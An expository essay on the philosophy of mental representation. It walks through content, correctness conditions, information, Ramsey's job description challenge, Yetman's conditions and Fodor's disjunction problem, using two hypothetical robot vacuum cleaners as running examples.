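# How to tell whether a system's internal state represents something

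## What it means to say that a state represents

A representation is a physical thing with a meaning, such as a map, a sentence or a road sign. Psychologists and neuroscientists hold that brains also contain representations, such as patterns of neural firing that are about the edge of a table or the way to some food. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a technical term that has nothing to do with intending. Franz Brentano described it in 1874 as a distinctive feature of thought. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) calls representational explanation the central resource of scientific psychology, but acknowledges that there is no agreed account of how an inner state comes to be about one thing and not another.

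Researchers can agree on everything an animal responds to and everything it does, and still disagree about what it represents. Shea lists two real disputes of this kind. One is whether infants represent what other people believe or only keep track of how other people behave. The other is whether a certain system of neurons represents another agent's goal or just the pattern of the movement. More data of the usual kind may not settle either dispute, so someone also has to say what would count as representing.

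### State, content and condition

The *state* is something physical inside the system, such as some cells firing or a charge in a memory chip. Philosophers also call it the vehicle, which Egan describes in *How to Think about Mental Content* as the thing that has causal powers and produces behaviour. The *content* is what would have to be true for the state to be correct, for instance that the food is to the left. The *condition* is the fact or feature of the world that the state concerns, if any, which in this case is where the food actually is.

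Content and condition are easy to confuse because they match whenever a state represents correctly. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, someone on a path sees a bush, mistakes it for a crouching animal and flees. The visual state concerns the bush, because that is what stands beside the path, but its content is that an animal is crouching there. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, borrows the words "topic" and "comment" for this distinction. The topic of a fuel gauge is the petrol in the tank, and its comment might be that the tank is almost empty.

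A state's content divides the ways the world might be into those that make the state correct and those that make it incorrect. This division gives the state's *correctness conditions*. Whether a state is correct therefore depends on both its content and the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with the belief that today is sunny. On a bright, cold morning that belief is true, but a belief that today is hot would be false. Some states give instructions instead of describing the world. A command to the muscles, for example, has the content that the arm goes up, and the body either carries it out or fails to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* calls this kind of content imperative and the descriptive kind indicative, and notes that indicative content is by far the most studied.

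Representation is puzzling mostly because whether a state is correct depends on things outside the system and makes no difference to the processing inside, yet still helps explain what the system does. For example, a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, contains cells that fire according to where the rat is. If the cells for the wrong place fire, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. Each burst of firing causes the next just as it would have if the rat had been in that place, but we still cite the error to explain the failure. Shea gives the everyday example of a man who misses his train because he thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. If he has the time wrong by fifteen minutes, that also explains why he reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes late.

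### Tree rings and fuel gauges

A tree usually adds one ring a year, so twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* treats such cases as natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire and Colleen's spots mean measles. Natural meaning cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire, even if someone thought it did. By contrast, the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when she doesn't have measles.

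Suppose that a tree grew no ring in one bad season and came down at thirteen years old with twelve rings in its trunk. Someone who counts the rings and concludes that the tree was twelve has made an error of inference. The rings themselves can't be wrong, because they are an effect of how the tree grew, including in the bad season, and there is no further standard they have to meet.

The rings carry *information*, which also cannot be wrong. Under the strict definition in Dretske's (1983) *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. False information is then no more a variety of information "than a decoy duck is a kind of duck". By that definition, the twelve rings never carried the information that the tree was twelve, because it was thirteen. A looser notion requires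 only statistical dependence, which comes in degrees and can be measured in bits. The rings do carry information about age in this sense, because ring counts vary with age. But this notion leaves no room for error either. The rings made an age of twelve likely, and that remains true even though the tree was thirteen.

If a car's fuel needle jams at the halfway mark, it stays there however much petrol is in the tank, so it no longer carries any information about the fuel. We still take the gauge to be about fuel, so if the tank is empty, we say the gauge is wrong to read half full.

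The gauge has something the rings lack, which is a job. Somebody put it in the dashboard to indicate the fuel level, and it keeps that job on the days when it does it badly. Dretske built his definition of a representational system on this idea: any system counts whose function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude. He was candid that this does not ask for much. A tachometer passes, and so does a doorbell. (Where a job could come from when nobody designed the thing is a hard question, and theories of function exist to answer it.)

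### Derived and original content

People gave the gauge its job, and they also give printed words their meanings. On the usual view, as Shea describes it, the letters "cat" are about cats because the word makes people think about cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of the percent sign and the red octagon at a junction, which have their meanings by collective arrangement. Philosophers call this kind of content *derived*. They call content *original*, underived, or sometimes intrinsic if a state would have it even if nobody ever interpreted the state.

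The argument that some content must be original is that explaining all content by interpretation leads to a regress. If ink gets its meaning from readers' thoughts, we still have to explain what gives those thoughts their meaning. If further thoughts interpret them, the same question arises about those further thoughts. Papineau concludes in *Teleosemantics* that we need an account of meaning that states have in their own right. Dretske used a recipe analogy, which is reproduced in *Robot Intentionality III*, a course page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi. A recipe for candy that lists candy among the ingredients may work, but it will not teach anyone what candy is. Similarly, a recipe for thought cannot include the attitudes of an interpreter, even if the interpreter is somebody else.

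A state with original indicative content would have to be capable of being false, and its content could not depend on interpreters. The tree's rings meet only the second condition. They depend on the tree's age whether or not anyone counts them, and Dretske remarks that information of this sort existed before people did, but it cannot be false. A printed sentence can be false, but only because there are readers. It is not obvious how a physical state could meet both conditions.

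Some philosophers think that a state can represent something only by being conscious. Papineau reports that this view is common. On this view, seeing a tree in itself presents a tree, and the power to represent comes with the experience. Shea does not claim to refute this, but he looks elsewhere because, he reasonably argues, an account of content ought to start from something less mysterious than content. Another approach, which he associates with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is to ascribe beliefs to a whole person based on what the person does, without claiming that any particular item in the head has the content. This is a respectable position about people, but it is not much help to a scientist who has recorded from a group of cells and wants to know what their firing represents, since her claim is about the cells.

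### Less than believing, understanding or feeling

Saying that a state represents something is a modest claim. People walking down a busy street constantly adjust their gait to the slope of the path and the people coming the other way, mostly without noticing. Shea counts the inner states that guide these adjustments as representations. He leaves beliefs, desires and conscious states out of his theory because they raise further difficulties.

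Philosophers disagree about how widely the modest notion applies. Dretske hoped it would cover seeing and believing. He argued that when we describe a creature as seeing or believing something, we are only saying what it represents and how, as we already do with gauges and detectors. Martin Davies, in a remark quoted at the start of Shea's book, thinks that correlation and function might account for the simple cases but are unlikely to work for beliefs. We can judge whether a particular state represents something without settling this dispute. A positive verdict means that the state has a content, and so can be correct or incorrect, but it leaves open whether the system believes that content, understands it, or feels anything.

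### Two vacuum cleaners

Two hypothetical robot vacuum cleaners illustrate what we have to judge when we ask whether a state represents something. Both clean a flat and return to a charging dock when the battery runs low.

The *beam-follower* is a cleaner with a bumper switch at the front, an infrared receiver on each side, and no memory of where it has been. When the bumper touches something, the cleaner backs off, turns through a random angle and drives on. The dock emits an infrared beam. Once the battery is low, a circuit compares the voltages of the two receivers and steers the cleaner towards the side with the stronger signal. If neither receiver picks up the beam, the cleaner keeps bumping and turning until one does.

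The *mapper* has the same wheels and bumper but no infrared receivers. As it drives, it counts the turns of its wheels and measures the distance to nearby objects with a laser. It uses these measurements to build a grid of the flat in its memory, marking each cell as free or blocked. It also stores an estimate of its own position and coordinates for the dock, which it recorded when it last drove off. When the battery is low, it computes a path across free cells from its estimated position to those coordinates and drives along it.

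In ordinary use, the beam-follower and the mapper look much alike, and an observer might well say of either that it knows where its dock is, but the states behind their behaviour are quite different. In the beam-follower, the candidate state is the difference between the two receiver voltages, with content like *the dock is to the left*. In the mapper, it is the stored pair of coordinates, with the content that the dock is at a certain spot, such as by the kitchen door. The condition in both cases is where the dock is.

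Engineers built both machines, so a critic could say that any content in either is borrowed from people, as the fuel gauge's is. That may be right, but the mapper differs from the gauge in at least one way. It can use its coordinates to get home without anyone reading them, whereas the gauge is useless until a driver looks at it.

### Two questions and the order of the steps

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent. If nothing would count as a mistake, calling the state correct adds nothing to saying that it occurred.

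*Does the state, rather than the surroundings, explain what the system does?* A picture of a black horse can cover a hole in the wall. Dretske points out that a picture of a white cow would cover it just as well, so what the picture depicts doesn't explain how it covers the hole. What an inner state represents might likewise make no difference to what the system does. For example, if a car's fuel gauge sticks at half, the engine still stops when the petrol runs out, because it runs on petrol whatever the gauge reads. Only the driver's behaviour depends on the needle. The gauge can therefore be wrong without explaining anything the car does, so whether a state can be wrong and whether it explains the system's behaviour are separate questions.

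An inner state is most useful when the system has to deal with something it cannot access directly. In his survey of earlier theories, Shea describes a model, named by Peter Godfrey-Smith and central to the theories of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, in which a representation is a stand-in. One part of the system reacts to the state as a guide to something that part cannot reach. It has to react in the right way, but it does not need to read or interpret anything.

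The steps below for judging whether a state represents something apply in the same order to an animal, a cleaner or a neural network, although a network needs its own instruments.

1. State the claim in full (which state, what content, which condition), and check that the state carries information about the condition and that behaviour depends on the state because of that information.
2. Check whether the state could be wrong, or whether one can always redescribe an apparent error as a correct report of something wider.
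3. Find what sets the standard of correctness, which might be evolution, learning, training or a designer.
4. Check whether the state goes on guiding action when the condition is absent or out of reach of the senses.
5. Check whether the content explains the behaviour, or whether a description of the surroundings would explain it equally well.
6. Decide what a positive result entitles anyone to say about the system as a whole.

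## State the claim and check information and use

The claim that the mapper "knows where the furniture is" is untestable because it specifies neither an internal state nor a behaviour for that state to explain. A testable version specifies the entry for one cell in the mapper's grid as the state, and that the cell is blocked as its content. The condition is whether something is on that patch of floor, and the behaviour to explain is that the mapper gets back to its dock without hitting the furniture.

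The claim also needs a rival explanation of the same behaviour that doesn't involve the representation. For the mapper, the obvious rival is that it touches a chair leg with its bumper, backs off and turns, without using the grid. In that case, wiping the grid should make no difference. But if the mapper steers by the grid, marking an empty patch of floor as blocked should make it detour around that patch.

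*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes this kind of comparison for the programs behind chatbots. The rival account is that they use a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12, so unfamiliar inputs are a good way to tell the two accounts apart. Some writers propose a looser kind of table that can handle such inputs. For example, a translation program might group the unfamiliar word "kitty" with "kitten" because they share pairs of letters, and so translate it as *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a program is plausibly comparing the word with stored representations of letter pairs. If so, the looser table is no longer a rival account, because it also contains representations.

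The behaviour should also cover more than one situation. As Yetman notes, a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. If the mapper could get home from only one starting point, a fixed sequence of turns would explain the trip equally well.

### Measuring the information

The next thing to check is whether the state carries any information about the condition. The usual measure is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Smoke and fire have a lot of it, which is why a fire brigade can act on smoke. If R is the state and Z is the condition, the definition is

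I(R;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R)

H(Z) is the *entropy* of the condition, the average surprise in learning the value of Z. Multiplying the probability of each possible value by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and changing the sign gives the entropy in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. H(Z|R) is the average entropy that remains once R is known. If R is independent of Z, knowing R removes no uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.

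Suppose the mapper's grid has 100 cells, furniture and walls occupy 50 of them, and the stored entries are right for 90% of the occupied cells and 90% of the empty ones.

| | Entry "blocked" | Entry "free" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell really occupied | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Cell really free | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Without the grid, a cell is as likely to be occupied as free, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Of the 50 cells with the entry "blocked", 45 are occupied, so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The remaining entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. An entry of "free" leaves the same entropy. The grid therefore carries roughly 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about each cell.

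This number measures information, not accuracy. In an emptier flat, where furniture occupies only 10 cells in 100, a grid with "free" in every cell would be right for 90% of cells but carry no information, because an entry that never varies can't reduce anyone's uncertainty. If a fault swapped every entry in the original grid, the grid would be wrong for 90% of cells and the mapper would drive into furniture. The grid would still carry 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew about the swap could recover just as much from it.

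Mutual information is also symmetrical. The furniture carries as much information about the grid as the grid does about the furniture, but nobody thinks the furniture represents the grid. Yetman acknowledges the symmetry and relies on further conditions to break it.

### Why information is not enough

Almost everything correlates with something, so carrying information about a thing is not enough to represent it. The mapper's grid carries information about the furniture, but also about where the carpet has kept its colour, because furniture shades it from the sun. Suppose the manufacturer has added a diagnostic log that copies every entry in the grid but that the route-planning program never reads. The log carries the same 0.53 bits as the grid. If carrying information were enough, the grid would represent the carpet, the log would represent the furniture, and almost everything in the flat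 would represent something.

Adding that some process responds to the state is not enough. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed a similar condition. On his definition, X designates Y for a process if the process, when it takes X as input, behaves in a way that depends on Y. The philosopher William Ramsey gives a counterexample in *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his 2007 book. His digestion sometimes takes in a cold beer, and what it does next depends on what he has already eaten, so Newell's definition implies that the beer designates that food.

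### Ramsey's job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey argues that scientists of the mind now call far too many things representations. He imagines a purely mechanical account of some mental capacity, which would presumably mention inner states that respond to particular inputs and help cause the output. On one popular usage, those states represent the inputs, so even this account would be representational. If every mechanism must qualify as representational, it would be uninformative to say that the brain's mechanisms do.

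Ramsey therefore poses what he calls the *job description challenge*. Anyone who says that an inner state is a representation has to explain, in terms that fit a physical mechanism, what that state does that makes it one. Suppose a biologist says that an organ contains a pump, but when her colleagues ask how it pumps, she replies that it absorbs a chemical. She may have discovered something important, but she has described a sponge, and wrongly calling it a pump will mislead anyone who then asks what it moves and where.

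A theory of where content comes from does not answer this challenge. Ramsey illustrates the difference with a compass. The needle's position depends on the direction of magnetic north, and that dependence may determine what the needle is about. But the needle serves as a representation because a walker uses it to find the way. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that people navigate with compasses. A brain has no walker inside it, so an answer has to describe how an internal state is used without assuming a second mind that uses it.

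In his challenge, Ramsey asks whether the state works in a recognisably representational way, and whether describing it as a representation helps to explain anything. He admits that this takes some judgement. These questions are easy to confuse with whether we can describe the system in representational terms, and whether we have to. We can describe anything that way, even a rock, by saying it acts on a belief that it ought to keep very still. We never have to, because a description in terms of physics is always available.

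Ramsey's main target is the *receptor notion*, which neuroscientists often put in terms of "detectors". He devotes the chapter *The receptor notion and its problems* to it. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* states the notion as the view that a state represents a condition if the condition regularly and reliably causes the state. On this view, cells in the visual cortex that fire when an edge appears in a certain place would count as representing, and so would cells in a frog that fire when a fly goes past and the mechanism that shuts a Venus flytrap's leaves when an insect touches them. Rusting iron would also represent water and oxygen, and the firing pin of a gun would represent the state of the trigger. Ramsey thinks this is absurd and that receptors are really relays.

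Dretske's more careful version also requires the state to have acquired its role *because* it carries the information. Ramsey answers that a system can exploit a reliable response without exploiting it as a representation. In an example Morgan (2013) discusses in *Representations gone mental*, someone plants a tree to give shade at a certain time of day. The planter relies on how the shadow depends on the sun, but only to keep cool. Someone who told the time by the same shadow would be using it as a representation.

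Ramsey makes the same complaint about some bacteria that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which point them towards magnetic north and so towards deeper water with less oxygen. Dretske says that the magnetosomes represent where that water is. *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors* (Salay, 2011) quotes Ramsey's objection that the bacterium's propellers do not use the magnets to discover anything. This requirement seems too strict. The mapper's planning program also does not discover anything from the grid in the way a walker does from a compass, yet Ramsey accepts maps inside machines as representations.

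### Replies to Ramsey

The shade example shows that a useful receptor need not be a representation, but it doesn't show that receptors never are. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat. Morgan points out that these neurons might both keep the fly cool and inform it about where the heat is, just as someone can read a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella and also learn about the rain.

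Morgan then considers the kind of representation Ramsey does accept, an inner model with the same structure as the thing it stands for. One of Ramsey's examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which steers the car along an S-shaped road. But the metal strip in a thermostat bends in proportion to the room's temperature, so it shares a structure with the temperature too. If the groove is a model of the road, it is hard to see why the strip is not a very simple model of the temperature. This is a strong objection to where Ramsey draws the line, but it also suggests that representation is not special to minds. Morgan thinks plants have states of this kind.

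Another reply tries to show that the information itself makes a difference. Ganson's *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* discusses predators that instinctively avoid brightly coloured frogs, which are too poisonous for a predator to learn from a mistake. Suppose that harmless mimics become common. The colours still produce the same visual state in the predator, and that state still makes it turn away. But the state now carries less information about poison, and the predator more often avoids frogs that would have made a good meal. The behaviour therefore succeeds less often because the information has changed, even though the mechanism has not.

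Dretske used much the same example to argue that the information has no effect on the behavior, since the predator turns away regardless. He and Ganson are explaining different things. The information does not explain why this predator turns away now, but it helps explain why turning away benefits the predator. That is a real explanatory role, but unfortunately the information carried by the firing pin's movement seems to have it too. If coat sleeves started catching on triggers, more shots would be accidents, so the pin's movement would carry less information about whether anyone meant to shoot, even though the mechanism would work exactly as before.

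Akagi defends the scientists more than the notion. They don't say that firing pins represent anything, so they can't be following the crude rule that Ramsey attributes to them. Akagi suggests that they apply the rule only to systems they see as organisms. Seeing something as an organism, in this sense, means attributing goals and behaviour to it and believing that it has mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Frogs easily qualify, but guns don't, because hardly anybody thinks a gun has goals of its own. Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans, falls somewhere in between.

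Akagi offers this only as an account of how scientists talk, and as such it is plausible. It is a poor test because the result depends on how readily the observer sees a machine as a creature, and Akagi allows that people may differ about that. The beam-follower and the mapper are also equally easy to see as creatures that want to get home, even though they differ internally.

In *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, Klein and Clutton (2021) question what the challenge requires. They distinguish esoteric semantics, the relation between a representation and the world, from exoteric semantics, the meaning a representation has within a computational framework. They find three ways of using cognitive science to answer Ramsey, and argue that two of them make the challenge trivial. The remaining one concerns how the two kinds of semantics interact. It has to be answered case by case,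 and the answer is sometimes yes. If they are right, no single answer applies to all receptors, and we may be unable to infer anything about flytraps from a conclusion about edge cells.

Salay goes further than Ramsey and concludes that nothing could justify calling a neuron a detector, because being a detector is a role in a larger system. A magnetised rod attracts metal wherever it is, but it is a metal detector only if somebody uses it to find metal. Salay is right about the role, but her conclusion doesn't follow. She compares detectors to worker ants, which are workers only because of what they do in a colony. Biologists can still identify an individual ant as a worker, as long as they know about the colony. Similarly, the evidence that a neuron is a detector has to include what the rest of the animal does when the neuron fires.

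### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman tries to say what the rest of the system has to do. A state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

1. *Information.* R carries information about z, so the mutual information is above zero.
2. *Exploitability.* S can exploit that information, which means that its z-related behaviour can depend on R in a way that fits the content.
3. *Behaviour.* Exploiting the information enables S to behave robustly in relation to z.
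4. *Role.* R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the city's streets. If its owner could use it only to mop up spilled milk, it would still carry this information, but the information would not be exploitable, because mopping has nothing to do with streets. "Enables" is a deliberately weak word, since the owner's glasses also enable a walk through the city. "Robustly" is stronger and means that the behaviour has to survive small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by whatever route is open. If we say that the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers all the routes, whereas we would need a new explanation for each route if we explained the behaviour in terms of muscles and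 nerves.

Yetman presents the conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still represent something. The conditions also don't require that the state could be wrong, for reasons covered in the next step.

The conditions rule out many unused correlates. The map carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but the owner does nothing related to ink, so the map does not represent the ink. The conditions also exclude the mapper's diagnostic log, because it has no part in the mechanism that steers the machine.

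The unfaded carpet is harder to exclude. The grid carries information about it, and the mapper reliably steers around it as long as nobody moves the furniture. We have to appeal to robustness and ask what would happen if someone moved the sofa. The mapper would scan the room again, mark the sofa's old place as free and drive across the bright rectangle of carpet, so its behaviour was never robustly related to the carpet. The condition gives the right answer only if we think to separate the sofa from the carpet and find out what happens.

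A case that separates two candidates can make it harder to choose between them. An entry of "blocked" in the mapper's grid could represent solid objects or only objects that reflect a laser, and in an ordinary flat both readings meet the conditions. If the flat has a glass table, the laser passes through it, so the grid marks those cells as free and the mapper runs into the table. The mapper's behaviour is then, if anything, more robustly related to reflective objects, and on that reading the grid contained no error. Information and use do not settle which reading is correct.

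Relays are a more serious problem for Yetman's conditions. The position of a gun's firing pin carries information about the trigger, and whether the gun fires depends on the pin. Pulling the trigger fires the gun in rain or frost and at any angle, and the pin is part of the mechanism. Yetman counts any organised physical entity as a system, so it is hard to see which condition the pin fails. The beam-follower passes for similar reasons, since the difference between its two voltages carries information about where the dock is and steers the machine towards it. Yetman's conditions are a good defence against the charge that every correlation would be a representation, but a much weaker one against Ramsey's complaint, which was mainly about relays.

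### Where this step goes wrong

A common mistake is to choose the condition after seeing the data. Suppose a researcher records from a cell in a rat's brain and compares its firing with a hundred conditions, such as the rat's speed, the time since its last meal and the brightness of the room. Even if the cell has nothing to do with any of them, about five will pass a test with a 5% false positive rate. Estimates of mutual information are especially prone to this problem because they cannot fall below zero, so when the true value is zero, chance can only push them up. The researcher should name the condition beforehand, or choose it using half of the recordings and test it on the other half.

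A strong, genuine response can also mislead us about which condition a state represents. Morgan describes an artificial neural network that Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units came to respond much like cells in the visual cortex that are described as edge and line detectors, and anyone looking only at their responses would have given them the same name. When Lehky and Sejnowski analysed what the units did in the network, the units appeared to be extracting the curvature of surfaces. They concluded that identifying a unit's function requires evidence about both what it responds to best and what the network does with its output.

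The other common mistake is to treat a by-product as a signal the system uses. An engineer who found the diagnostic log first might well conclude that it was the mapper's map. The log matches the flat as well as the grid does, so measuring the match further would not reveal her error. She has to change the log and see whether the mapper drives differently.

Even then she needs to make the right change. Wiping the whole memory would probably stop the mapper, but that would show only that it needs its memory to run. Changing a single entry from "free" to "blocked" is a much better test, because the claim predicts a specific result, a detour around that cell and no others. A negative result can also mislead. If the planning program switches to a spare copy whenever the grid looks damaged, changing the grid alone may have no effect, even though the mapper normally steers by it.

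## Check whether the state could be wrong

The mapper's grid was wrong about the glass table if its entries represent solid objects, but not if they represent only things that reflect a laser. Anyone who says a state is wrong has to make a similar choice about what it represents, because some other content would nearly always make it right.

The choice matters because information can't be wrong. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard describes this problem for theories on which a state represents a condition by corresponding to it. The state is correct as long as the correspondence holds, and once it fails, the state no longer represents the condition and so can't be wrong about it. A theory of content therefore has to explain why a state, such as the jammed fuel gauge's reading, keeps its content when the correspondence fails.

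### A cow at dusk

Suppose that horses regularly set off a certain state in someone's brain. On the simplest account of what the state means, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a type of state means whatever reliably causes it. One evening a cow at the far end of a field sets off the state. We would like to say that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. In *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, Robert Cummins sets out what a mistake of this sort would involve. In the cow's case, three things have to be true together:

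1. A cow has caused the state.
2. The state means *horse*.
3. The cow is not a horse.

But according to the crude causal theory, the state means whatever causes it, and a cow at dusk has just caused it. So the state means *horse or cow at dusk*, and item 2 is false. The state is correct because there is a cow at dusk in the field. If a donkey in fog sets it off next week, we add donkeys in fog to the content, and the state is correct again. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction is a statement built with "or".

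Cummins argues that counting only reliable causes would not exclude a fluke like the cow, because any cause can be made reliable by describing it in enough detail. That cow, at that distance and in that light, would presumably set off the state again. Some mistakes are reliable even without a detailed description. A person who cannot tell shrews from mice may take shrews for mice every time.

Once the list includes everything that could cause the state, the content amounts to *one of the causes of this state is present*. That is true whenever the state occurs, so the supposed content, like information, cannot be false.

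The list also has to include causes other than look-alikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions drugs, tumours and electrodes, any of which might set off a state that means *dog*. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" might do so too. Someone who thinks of a dog on hearing it has made no mistake, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* conclude that the disjunction problem can apparently arise even without false beliefs. The list also has to include causes between the animal and the brain, such as the pattern of light on the retina through which a horse sets off the state. We therefore need a reason to say that the state is about the horse and not the pattern.

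An obvious repair is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. Dennis Stampe proposed something like this in 1977. Fodor found a problem with it even if we grant that the state means *horse* in good light, because we still need a reason to think that it means *horse* at dusk. Perhaps it means *horse* by day and *horse or cow* in the evening, in which case it is correct at both times. (Many philosophers appeal instead to what the state is supposed to respond to, an answer that belongs to the next step.)

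### A chair that someone has moved

Suppose someone moves a kitchen chair while the mapper is cleaning the bedroom. The entry for the chair's old place still reads "blocked", so the mapper goes round a patch of bare floor on its way home. We could call the entry false, taking it to mean that something is there now, or true, taking it to mean that something was there at the last scan.

This redescription changes the tense of the content instead of adding an "or". The causes of the entry cannot rule it out, since yesterday's chair did cause the entry, but the planning program's behavior counts against it. The program keeps every "blocked" cell out of the route that the mapper is about to drive, and it treats an entry from last week exactly like one from a minute ago. This makes sense if the entry is a claim about the present, but it would be an odd way to treat a record of the past, which becomes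 a worse guide to the floor as it gets older.

The past-tense reading would better fit a machine that stored the time of each scan and used an entry's age to estimate whether the cell is still blocked. If someone had moved the chair since the scan, the entry would still be a true record, and the error would be in the estimate. Similarly, someone who insists that the mapper's entry is only a record has to add that the program relies on the false assumption that the furniture hasn't moved. The mapper has no separate state for this assumption, so it is simpler to attribute the error to the entry.

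### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution does not mention normal conditions or functions. He points out that the two causes of the horse state are not on an equal footing. The cow sets it off only because it looks like a horse and horses set it off. If horses didn't, cows at dusk wouldn't either. But if the person learned to recognise cows in bad light, horses would still set off the state. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a state means *horse* if:

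1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, its doing so depends on the fact that horses cause it, and horses' causing it does not depend on the other thing in return.
3. This dependence holds at a given moment, and is not just a matter of how the connections came about.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate earlier. Without that condition, the theory would seem to imply that the dog's saliva means *food*. But the bell's effect depends on food only historically. If food suddenly stopped making the trained dog salivate, the bell might still make it salivate for a while.

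Asymmetric dependence also allows contents that contain an "or". A household alarm might have one sensor for smoke and another for carbon monoxide. Either sensor would still set off the alarm without the other, so the alarm means *smoke or carbon monoxide*.

The main objection is that the theory assumes what it was meant to explain. The state is only some neurons firing, and an electrode could make them fire directly, without involving horses. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that almost any brain state has causes of this kind, so real brain states would rarely, if ever, meet the second condition. In the cow's case, the obvious explanation for the dependence is that the person takes the cow for a horse. But this explanation assumes that the state means *horse*, and Fodor cannot use the state's meaning to explain the dependence if the dependence gives the state its meaning.

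Fodor can try to explain the dependence by looks alone. Horses have a horsey look that causes the state, and cows at dusk share that look. In *Covariance II*, Cummins examines this version with an example about mice and shrews, asking which causal link we imagine removing.

| Link we cut | Do horses still set off the state? | Do cows at dusk? |
|---|---|---|
| From the horsey look to the state | No | No |
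| From cows to the horsey look | Yes | No |
| From horses to the horsey look | No | Yes |

Fodor has to show that cows set off the state only because horses do, and that horses would set it off even if cows didn't. He shows the first by cutting the link from the look to the state, and the second by cutting the link from cows to the look. No single cut gives both results. For example, if we cut the link from horses to the look by imagining that a disease has disfigured every horse, cows at dusk still set off the state, so they no longer depend on horses to do so. Cummins admits that this argument is not decisive, because Fodor could stipulate which link to cut for which question. But he objects that it is then hard to believe that the state means *horse* because of these facts.

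The theory does worse with the mapper. Chairs produce laser echoes, and echoes produce entries in the grid. If echoes stopped producing entries, chairs would stop too. But if every chair were made of glass, chairs would no longer produce entries, while echoes from other things still would. The link from chairs to entries therefore depends on the link from echoes to entries, but not the reverse. By Fodor's conditions, a "blocked" entry then means *laser echo*, and the grid was never wrong about the glass table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for animals and notes that it is unrealistic to suppose they perceive a thing through a single channel. But with several channels, there may be no basic law for the others to depend on, in which case the theory gives the state no content.

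### Errors the system can detect

Someone standing near the cow can see that the horse state is wrong, but the person who has the state can't, at least for the moment. Bickhard thinks theories like Fodor's account only for error that exists for an observer. To apply asymmetric dependence, an observer has to compare the state with the animals in the field, and the person has no independent access to those animals. Bickhard objects to theories of function for the same reason, since a frog that snaps at a pebble can't check whether its ancestors' states responded to flies. He therefore demands *system-detectable error*, meaning that a state represents something for a system only if the system itself can detect when the state is wrong.

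One of Bickhard's examples is a molecule that docks on a cell and triggers useful activity. A poison that mimics the molecule also triggers the activity, but only because the original molecule can. This is asymmetric dependence, yet it would be odd to say that the cell has mistaken the poison for something else. Bickhard concludes that we can explain the case fully in terms of function, without mentioning representation.

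A system that tried to detect its own errors by comparing a state with the world would need another state to represent the world, and that one might be wrong too. Bickhard's solution is to keep the comparison inside the system. A frog's nervous system might indicate that the frog could now flick its tongue and would then enter the internal state that normally follows eating. If the frog flicks its tongue and ends up in some other state, the indication has failed, and the failure can affect what the frog does next. The indication depends on something edible being within reach, but the frog doesn't have to represent that condition separately.

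Fodor thought that frogs could not recover from their errors. In a passage quoted in *Representationalism and Rationality*, he says that he and Macbeth can correct their mistakes, but frogs have no way of telling flies from pellets. Bielecka and Miłkowski, who quote him, allow that he may be right about frogs. They are interested in error detection because people and animals learn from their mistakes, which they think requires at least rudimentary representation. Negative feedback alone is not enough, because a control system can use it to adjust a model of its surroundings without being sensitive to the model's content. They are more impressed by a system that checks its model against several sources at once. In *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, they argue that this kind of error detection makes the truth or falsity of a state causally relevant.

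This seems slightly too strong, because such a check responds to disagreement rather than falsity. If the mapper's bumper jams, the machine may register a chair where there is none and overwrite a correct entry. The check is useful because falsity often leads to disagreement, but it can discard a true state as easily as a false one.

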